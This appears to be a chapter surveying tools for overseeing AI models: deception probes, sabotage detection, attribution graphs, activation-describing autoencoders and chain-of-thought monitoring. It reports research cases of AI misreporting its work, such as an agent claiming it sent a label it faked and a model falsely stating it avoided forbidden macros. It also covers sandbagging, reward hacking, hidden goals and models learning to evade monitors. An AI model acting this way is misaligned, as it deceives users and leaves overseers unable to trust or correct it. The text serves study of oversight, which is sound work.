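A linear probe can work only if the layer represents the property in a way a weighted sum can pick out. If a property were present whenever exactly one of two activations was high, and absent otherwise, no choice of weights would separate the cases. The labels also have to be right. Even then, the probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of examples, which may not be the property the developer wanted to detect.

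The developer doesn't need to know what any single activation means. A probe can work well while almost everything else about the model remains unknown, including how the model computed the property, whether it uses that property, and what it would do with another input. Probes therefore fit premise 3 very well, because checking one case takes almost no computation. Premise 4 is harder to satisfy, because a probe's error rate is measured on particular examples.

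A probe can work on new kinds of deception only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe how a system can behave in a certain way without any consistent internal sign of it. A model could in principle look up every reply in an enormous table, where the positions of any lies would follow no pattern that a probe could learn. A less extreme example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. Its search can find these moves without any number inside the program representing the idea. Smith and colleagues don't expect language models to work exactly like this, but whether these models have a consistent internal sign of deception is an empirical question.

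### Honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) got an encouraging early result with a simple design, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). They ran each plain factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers supplied the model's reply themselves, for example "The blue whale is the...", so its text was the same in both cases. They also left out the last five tokens, so the probe couldn't learn from whether the finished statement was true. The two groups of activations could then differ only because of the instruction.

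*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested the probe on replies that a model had written itself in very different situations. In one, the model acted as a trading bot and could hide its insider trading from its boss. In another, it deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, even though none of its training examples involved trading or safety tests.

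The recall figure has held up less well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the original paper described averaging over each reply first. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on the roleplay scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so this kind of mistake doesn't affect it.

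### Catching sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested whether larger probes trained on more data could compete with language models that monitor agents by reading what they do. They collected 163,016 transcripts, called FIBS. In half of them, the model says something that contradicts the earlier text. Most transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which the model answers truthfully or falsely.

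They then gave agents ordinary computer tasks and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden side task. After each step they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They scored the activations once with "Yes" filled in as the reply and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores. A probe trained on false statements can detect sabotage this way because "No" would be false if the agent had just done something the user didn't ask for.

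The best probes had only slightly higher AUROCs than the best text-reading monitors, with 0.987 against 0.977 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 against 0.976 on the BashArena tasks. The difference was much larger at a 1% false-positive rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the share of steps flagged after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for Kimi K3, the strongest text-reading monitor. The best probe also did better for the two other large agents.

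The comparison favours the probes in some ways. The monitors couldn't read the agents' written reasoning, which might have revealed the side task. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data itself, whereas an overseer would have to set it in advance. The recall figures are also per step, so they don't give the share of sabotage attempts a probe would catch. Flagging half the harmful steps might catch every attempt, but an alarm at the fifth harmful step could come too late to prevent the damage.

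The best probes were nonlinear. One used information about how activations vary together across tokens, and another was a small transformer that read several tokens and six layers. Simpler probes often did nearly as well, but when Kimi K3 was the agent in SHADE-Arena, an average of single-layer linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, while the two nonlinear designs reached 0.98. For the three largest agents, the probes were still improving when the researchers had used all their training data.

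### A high AUROC with few cases caught

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that misreport their work. The agents did everyday tasks with some added difficulty or pressure. One agent had to forward an email containing a return label, but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote a text file with the original filename, sent that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what had happened, and its verdicts served as labels for the probes.

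The researchers tested a probe for outright false claims on 37 runs that contained one and 295 that didn't. Its AUROC was 0.979. The table shows how many of the 37 runs it caught at different false-positive rates.

| False positives per ordinary turn | Runs with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and an overseer who checks millions of outputs can use only the lowest of these rates. A score of 0.979 is possible even if about 2% of the other runs rank above most of the dishonest ones. A threshold that allows only 1% false positives would then miss most of the dishonest runs. The 5% threshold caught every dishonest run, but it allows five times as many false positives.

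With only 37 cases, the measured recall of 18.9% is compatible with a true recall between about 8% and 35%. The false-positive rate is measured per conversation turn but recall is measured per run, so the share of honest runs with a false alarm could be above 1%. The AUROC implies that this share was below 3% at the strictest threshold.

The activations also came from a different model than the false claims did. Gemini models wrote the test transcripts, and the researchers ran the text through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get activations. So this probe detected how a false report affects a model that reads it. A probe on the agent's own activations might do better, because it could also pick up information the agent had when it wrote the report.

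### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes for Gemini, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues. These probes detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks rather than deception by the model, but they have the same practical problem, which is that real inputs differ from training examples.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request came with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. They also tested the probes on requests altered with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) and on requests that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. The table shows the error rates of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts and judged them directly.

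| Detector | Missed: long prompts | Missed: jailbreaks | Missed: stories | False alarms: long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Best-supported new design | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The ordinary linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and the 500 tokens of a harmful request score 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request raises the average only from −1 to about −0.997.

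Using the highest token score would solve this problem, but then a single harmless token could raise a false alarm. If one token in a million scored high by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for further tests. It takes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest average.

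Training on long prompts also helped. A different design missed 87.9% of long attacks without it and 1.3% with it, but training became 22 times as expensive. No probe or language model did best on every kind of input, and the stories show that attackers who adapt can still get many requests through.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it makes sense to combine them in a setup like OpenAI's stacked monitors. The probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini. When it sent 8% of the prompts to Gemini, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though these estimates are very uncertain.

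### Different kinds of deception

A probe's performance also varies with the kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe design on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies by Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689. The highest was 0.984, on a set where the prompt told the model to lie, and the lowest was 0.374, on a set where the model was under pressure to contradict something it had learned.

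They trained 2,000 probes in different ways to find out what affects performance. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5% and the choice of layer for 2.7%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best single probe averaged 0.721 over the ten datasets. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

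The second figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers picked and scored each probe on the same data. When they picked a probe using half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half, their pick came first 45% of the time. In a separate test with artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases. So specialised probes help an overseer who knows what kind of deception to expect. Without that knowledge, an overseer could run all 16, but if each had a 1% false-positive rate and they erred independently, together they would flag about 15% of honest outputs.

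The activations seem to contain the information needed to detect these lies, since probes trained on examples from the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines why a probe trained on one dataset fails on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on roleplay scenarios scored 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), while a probe trained on sandbagging examples scored 0.869.

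They then found the 100 directions in which the activations varied most across the roleplay data. Limiting the probe to about 14 of these directions raised its score on sandbagging to 0.832, even though its weights still came from roleplay examples. But the researchers needed labelled examples of sandbagging to choose those directions. When a language model chose directions by describing what each seemed to represent, without seeing any sandbagging, the score rose only to 0.662. The same method worked much better for reports about insider trading, where it raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881.

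A probe can also flag honest outputs. The general probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model that had been told to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. The question was whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. Perhaps the probe had learned to detect departures from what a role requires, and this role required the model to mislead. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies classified the answer correctly.

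### When two properties coincide in training

Suppose an overseer wants a probe that detects whether a coding agent's tests passed, to compare with what the agent reports. The agent's reports are honest in all the training examples. Imagine the layer has just two activations. The first is 1 if the tests passed and −1 if they failed. The second is 3 if the agent is about to report a pass and −3 if it is about to report a failure.

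In the training data, the tests passed exactly when the agent reported a pass. The activations are therefore always (1, 3) or (−1, −3), and the labels fit both properties equally well. Logistic regression gives more weight to the activation that varies more, so it finds weights in the ratio 1 to 3. The table shows the scores this probe would give, with b = 0, and those of a second probe that reads only the first activation.

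| Tests | Agent's report | Activations | Weights (1, 3) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passed | passed | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| failed | failed | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| failed | passed | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |
| passed | failed | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |

Both probes are perfect on honest reports. On dishonest ones, the first probe is wrong every time, and its AUROC is 0. When the tests fail and the agent reports a pass, the probe also indicates a pass, so it falsely reassures the overseer in the case it is needed to catch. If the training data also included dishonest reports, labelled with the actual test results, logistic regression would give the weights (1, 0), because the second activation would no longer help.

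Jayabahu found the same effect in real models. In a game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it lied to the rival every time. Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the final layer averaged 0.006 over three training runs. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

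The score of 0.006 means that the probe ranks the cases almost perfectly in reverse; a probe that found no information would score about 0.5. This happens if the probe follows the answer the model is supposed to give. Measured against that answer, the same probe scores 0.994. A developer who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

Testing a probe on additional honest conversations wouldn't reveal the problem. In a related experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. The coincidence doesn't always produce a bad probe, however. Two other models had learned to give rivals one fixed answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained only on conversations with allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969.

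Some of the improvement from mixed training may come from the extra examples, since the mixed training set was about twice as large. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe might also be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. In a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit, probes with mixed training scored 0.872 and 0.958 in two tests with Llama, but none of the models in that version lied reliably. Jayabahu doesn't claim that coinciding labels explain the below-chance scores in other studies, such as the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues reported.

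Most importantly, the repair requires correctly labelled examples of the model being dishonest. These are easy to produce in the game because the experimenter chose the bit, but outside the game somebody has to establish that a model really was deceiving.

### Who decides that a model is lying?

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception, which they define as an AI trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned a habit, much as a stick insect misleads birds without intending to. A detector of strategic deception might be correct in not flagging those answers, but a test that labelled them as deceptive would count this as a failure.

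Roleplay raises a similar doubt. In one widely used test, the prompt tells the model that it guards a secret facility and has to answer the President's questions about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but its reply included stage directions about its posture and expression. It may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, but it dropped less plausible roles as soon as they asked it to stop. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

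These difficulties make testing circular. To confirm that a statement is a lie, researchers must establish that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that test sets can therefore contain only lies that some other method can expose, and those may be the easier ones to detect.

Probes can reduce the circularity by targeting something easier to establish than deceptive intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues train theirs to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. In most of their training data, the transcript contains evidence of what the model believes, for example when a tool has just reported the opposite of what the model says. In one test, they asked a model the same exam question ten times and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. They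 then gave the model a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as a knowing falsehood. This is a reasonable measure, but a hint can also change what a model believes, so the problem of shifting beliefs remains.

Cooney and colleagues tried to confirm directly what their models believed. They trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it, and kept only the cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the denial was false. One model treated the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence about going to a bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The better version of this model acted on the hidden belief in 78% of new situations where gender was relevant, which suggests that it had learned more than a memorised denial.

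The table compares three detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell and on lies told by these specially trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
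| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which suggests that its scores still carried some information but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary text, was in the wrong place. The probe also failed on a model that had not been trained to keep the secret about gender but was told to in a prompt. So part of the problem was the kind of lie rather than how the model came to tell it.

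A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues returned to seven of these hidden behaviours and added a model of their own. Their large probe reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It scored lower on the two models with beliefs about gender (0.81 and 0.83) and on one that deliberately made mistakes in mathematics (0.63). One test used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them had it, so a reader of the text alone could not have told which was lying. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. However, a simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny lying when asked, did about as well across the eight models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

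The model they added steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and treats users of the free service normally. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that in the conversations with free users the model, in a sense, didn't believe it had the goal. If so, the probe was right about those conversations, but an overseer who used its result to judge the whole model would have been badly misled.

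Researchers have also tested probes on lies that nobody planted for an experiment. Several models developed in China give false answers about politically sensitive subjects but sometimes answer the same questions truthfully. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This evidence is closer to real use, but another model labelled the answers as true or false, and those labels don't prove that the false answers were lies.

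How much the circle matters depends on what the overseer wants to conclude. Cooney and colleagues consider it well out of reach to use a detector to show, with high confidence, that a model doesn't hold some belief. They distinguish this from using a detector as one source of evidence among several. For that use, the detector only has to pick up something that goes along with misbehaviour, and researchers can often label misbehaviour from the record of what an agent did, as in the sabotage experiments, without knowing what it believed. But in all these experiments the models had no reason to avoid setting off the probe, and training a model under pressure to avoid doing so can weaken the probe.

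## Explaining one output: internal causes and written reasoning

A probe returns a single number. An overseer who wants to know more can ask for a local explanation of the output, which might expose misbehaviour without anyone understanding the whole model. But the explanation has to be true, and models can easily produce plausible but false explanations.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but its internal computation was quite different.

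An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes the computation that actually produced the output. Haiku's explanation was plausible but unfaithful. That mismatch does no harm in arithmetic, but a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a harmful output could persuade an overseer to stop investigating.

### Crediting parts of the input

Two older methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), explain an output by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to it. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model near the original input. SHAP divides the output among the input's features using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Both only require running the model, so they work on any network.

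SHAP's credits are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output. They are also linear, meaning a feature's credit in the sum of two models is the sum of its credits in each. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) shows that methods with these two properties can establish little.

Suppose two lending models use only an applicant's income. Both give an applicant who earns 50,000 a score of 0.7, and each model's scores average 0.5 over all applicants. Under completeness, income must then get a credit of 0.2 in both models. But near 50,000, the first model's score could rise with income while the second's falls. The applicant can't tell from the credit whether earning a little more would help.

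The theorem generalises this example. For any credit a feature might receive, and any way the output might depend on that feature near the given input, a rich enough class of models contains one that behaves that way while every complete and linear method gives the feature that credit. A test that relies only on the credit is therefore no better than guessing at telling whether the output rises or falls with the feature. However, an overseer could find this out by running the model again with a slightly higher income, so the theorem limits these methods rather than the study of single cases in general.

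Credits can also fail on simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate credits cannot represent some functions that have just one group of correlated features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two words both appear and 0 otherwise. Removing either word lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. Each word would need a credit of 1, but the two credits would also have to add up to 1. Crediting the pair as a group solves this, but it still doesn't show what the model did with the words.

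### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs try to show the steps between input and output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them in five steps.

1. **Train a replacement.** A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers process the information at each token. Neurons in the MLP layers often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train substitute units, called features, which more often correspond to one recognisable concept. With x_ℓ for the model's activations at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the estimated MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

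   a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ.

E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the true output, and penalises activating many features at once. The largest replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The replacement makes mistakes. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, it agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only half of a set of test prompts. For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers add an error term wherever the replacement is wrong, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original. This is true by construction, so it is no evidence that both work in the same way.

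3. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each connection has a strength, equal to the activation of the first node times a weight. The strengths of a feature's incoming connections add up to its value before the threshold. If two features contribute 1.0 and 0.6 and an error term contributes 0.4, the total is 2.0, and a fifth of it has no explanation.

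4. **Simplify it.** A program removes the least influential nodes. This typically cuts their number by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles.

5. **Test it by intervention.** The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers suppress a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

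### Checking the model's account of 36 + 59

In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, for instance as roughly 92. Together, the paths narrow the answer to 95.

The interventions support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit, the path for the last digit of the sum failed, but the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the reverse effect. If the model had used the school method, in which the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, interfering with the ones should have disturbed both digits.

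Some individual results are harder to interpret. After the researchers suppressed the 6, the model answered 98, which would fit either method because 39 + 59 is 98. After they suppressed the 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would suggest an answer ending in 2. The evidence against the school method comes from the separation of the paths, not from these wrong answers. That evidence doesn't show that Haiku lied, because the model may have learned from human writing how people explain addition.

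Interventions can also confirm that a model took the expected steps. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between the prompt and the answer, and replaced them with features for California taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". It therefore seems to have identified the state first, although the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

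### When the graphs are uninformative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they published only successful examples.

One common problem is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given. Asked which of three dates was the end of the Second World War, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. A graph also normally shows only active features, so if a model invents an answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features, those features are missing from the graph.

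A more worrying case for an overseer was a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace why because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The replacement model is likely to work poorly on unusual prompts like this, because it was trained on more ordinary text. The error terms at least show the overseer that part of the explanation is missing, but nothing in the graph shows when attention steps are missing.

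Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness more broadly, by making the same changes in the original model and in its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer, so a graph may describe short chains of causes well but long ones badly.

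### Describing activations in words

Reading a graph takes skill and time. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that produces ordinary sentences instead, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that it developed the tool because the output of earlier ones still needed interpreting.

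A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at one token and describes them in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

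A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can get a high score on this measure without being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

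The tool helped to explain a misleading report by Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the user would have wrongly believed that the code tool had returned it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the code tool. An attribution graph supported this, as features for "ends in 91" from the question outweighed those for "ends in 92" from the code tool's result.

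The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it required judgement, and another reader might have treated the word "deception" as proof of intent.

The tool often invents details. Given a text about Korean history, it named a historical record that the text never mentioned. Its statements about general themes were more reliable than its specific claims, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. An overseer can check claims about the text by reading it, but this doesn't work for the useful claims, which are about what the model was thinking.

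Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested such claims indirectly. They checked the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed such signs, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work did, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs, as one would expect if they reflect a real suspicion.

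On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, however, the descriptions revealed the suspicion less often than the model's own text did, because the randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the short passage where the suspicion appeared. Describing every token would avoid this, but each description is about 500 tokens long, so a 10,000-token transcript would require generating and reviewing about five million tokens of description.

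Related tools called activation oracles let an overseer ask a specific question, such as whether the model believes it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles whose scores moved by up to ten points when the question's wording changed slightly. These oracles also confidently gave made-up answers. Because a question can suggest its own answer, an unprompted description that mentions a suspicion of being evaluated is somewhat better evidence that the model has that suspicion.

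### The reasoning a model writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is a local explanation that the overseer gets without special tools, and a second model can read it while the first model is writing it.

The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses it as it works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that monitoring it should therefore remain useful for tasks too difficult to do without written reasoning. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before writing something down. That is enough to add two small numbers, but if a task needs more steps, as planning a long cyberattack probably does, the model has to write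 down some intermediate results.

The argument implies that the model must write something, but people may not be able to follow the text. Some harmful acts also need very little reasoning. A coding agent already familiar with a program might plant a security hole by changing one character. And the argument applies only to reasoning that the task requires, so a model could work out an attack in writing without including the reason for it.

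*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The paper distinguishes both from faithfulness. Haiku's account of its addition would do well on legibility and coverage because it is clear and includes every step, but the model didn't take those steps.

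A monitor can also seem better at assessing reasoning than it is. If its task is to predict which answers are wrong, it might succeed by detecting which questions are hard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which monitors must find the first error in a fixed piece of reasoning.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers can test whether a model leaves out what influenced its answer by adding a cue that changes the answer, then checking whether the model mentions the cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without a cue, it always gave an odd number. When the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

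The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were punished, turned the edit into a change in the model's activations, and applied it at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the reward influenced the answer.

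This result is weaker evidence about chains of thought in general. Picking a number requires no written reasoning, so the model could do it without mentioning the reward. The effect also depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

A case from the training of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was closer to real work. The task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader, but nothing it wrote mentioned this. An overseer could have caught the false statement by reading the script, without an explanation of the model's motives.

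Korbak and colleagues report that when models exploit a flaw in their training, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document, they frequently describe this in their chain of thought. A chain of thought that describes misbehaviour is therefore a good reason to investigate, but one that doesn't is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Activations can contain information missing from the text. In one comparison, a linear probe on activations from the chain of thought predicted unsafe answers better than people or language models that read the text.

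### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how well an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) presents a set of tests for this and concludes that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, compares models from several companies at their highest reasoning settings. OpenAI's models tended to be easier to monitor, although this comparison left out the tests that require tools.

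On 5 March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control how they write their reasoning. A model that could write its reasoning in any way it was told to might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The result is reassuring about the models of the time, but later models could acquire that control.

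On 5 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked developers to report such changes.

OpenAI published a less optimistic study on 10 November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) assesses monitorability indirectly, through how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict ordinary text better before further training can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Pachocki concludes that models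 will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Both measures are imperfect, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. But they weaken the argument from hard tasks, because a later model may be able to solve silently a task that an earlier model could solve only by writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times and so can take more steps before it has to write anything.

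Training can also teach a model to hide its reasoning. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor learned to write reasoning that evaded the monitor. Developers can avoid rewarding or punishing the chain of thought, but they have sometimes graded it by accident.

Training may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output, which requires no monitor and no labelled examples. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through shortening, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. However, a chain of thought that only stated the answer in advance would let a reader predict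 the output perfectly without explaining what caused it.

### What monitors catch in use

OpenAI used a monitor to read the chain of thought, actions and final outputs of an agent that was learning to write software. The agent discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. Staff noticed each one and fixed the bugs that made it possible, and the cheating then declined. The monitor flagged every example of cheating that OpenAI chose to publish, which shows that it can catch cheating but not what fraction of all cheating it catches.

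OpenAI later monitored coding agents doing real work inside the company, and reported in March 2026 that its monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, along with other cases. This is encouraging, because employees hadn't designed their reports to suit the monitor. But people report only what they notice, and misbehaviour that a person misses when reading an agent's work may also be harder for a monitor to recognise.

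OpenAI's stack of monitors, described on 29 October, is meant to let staff intervene before an incident escalates. The company tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Each method covers a weakness of another. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only cases that somebody had already noticed. Simulated attacks can be harder to spot, but they are limited to what their designers thought of. An audit can find cases that nobody expected, but only if the auditor recognises them.

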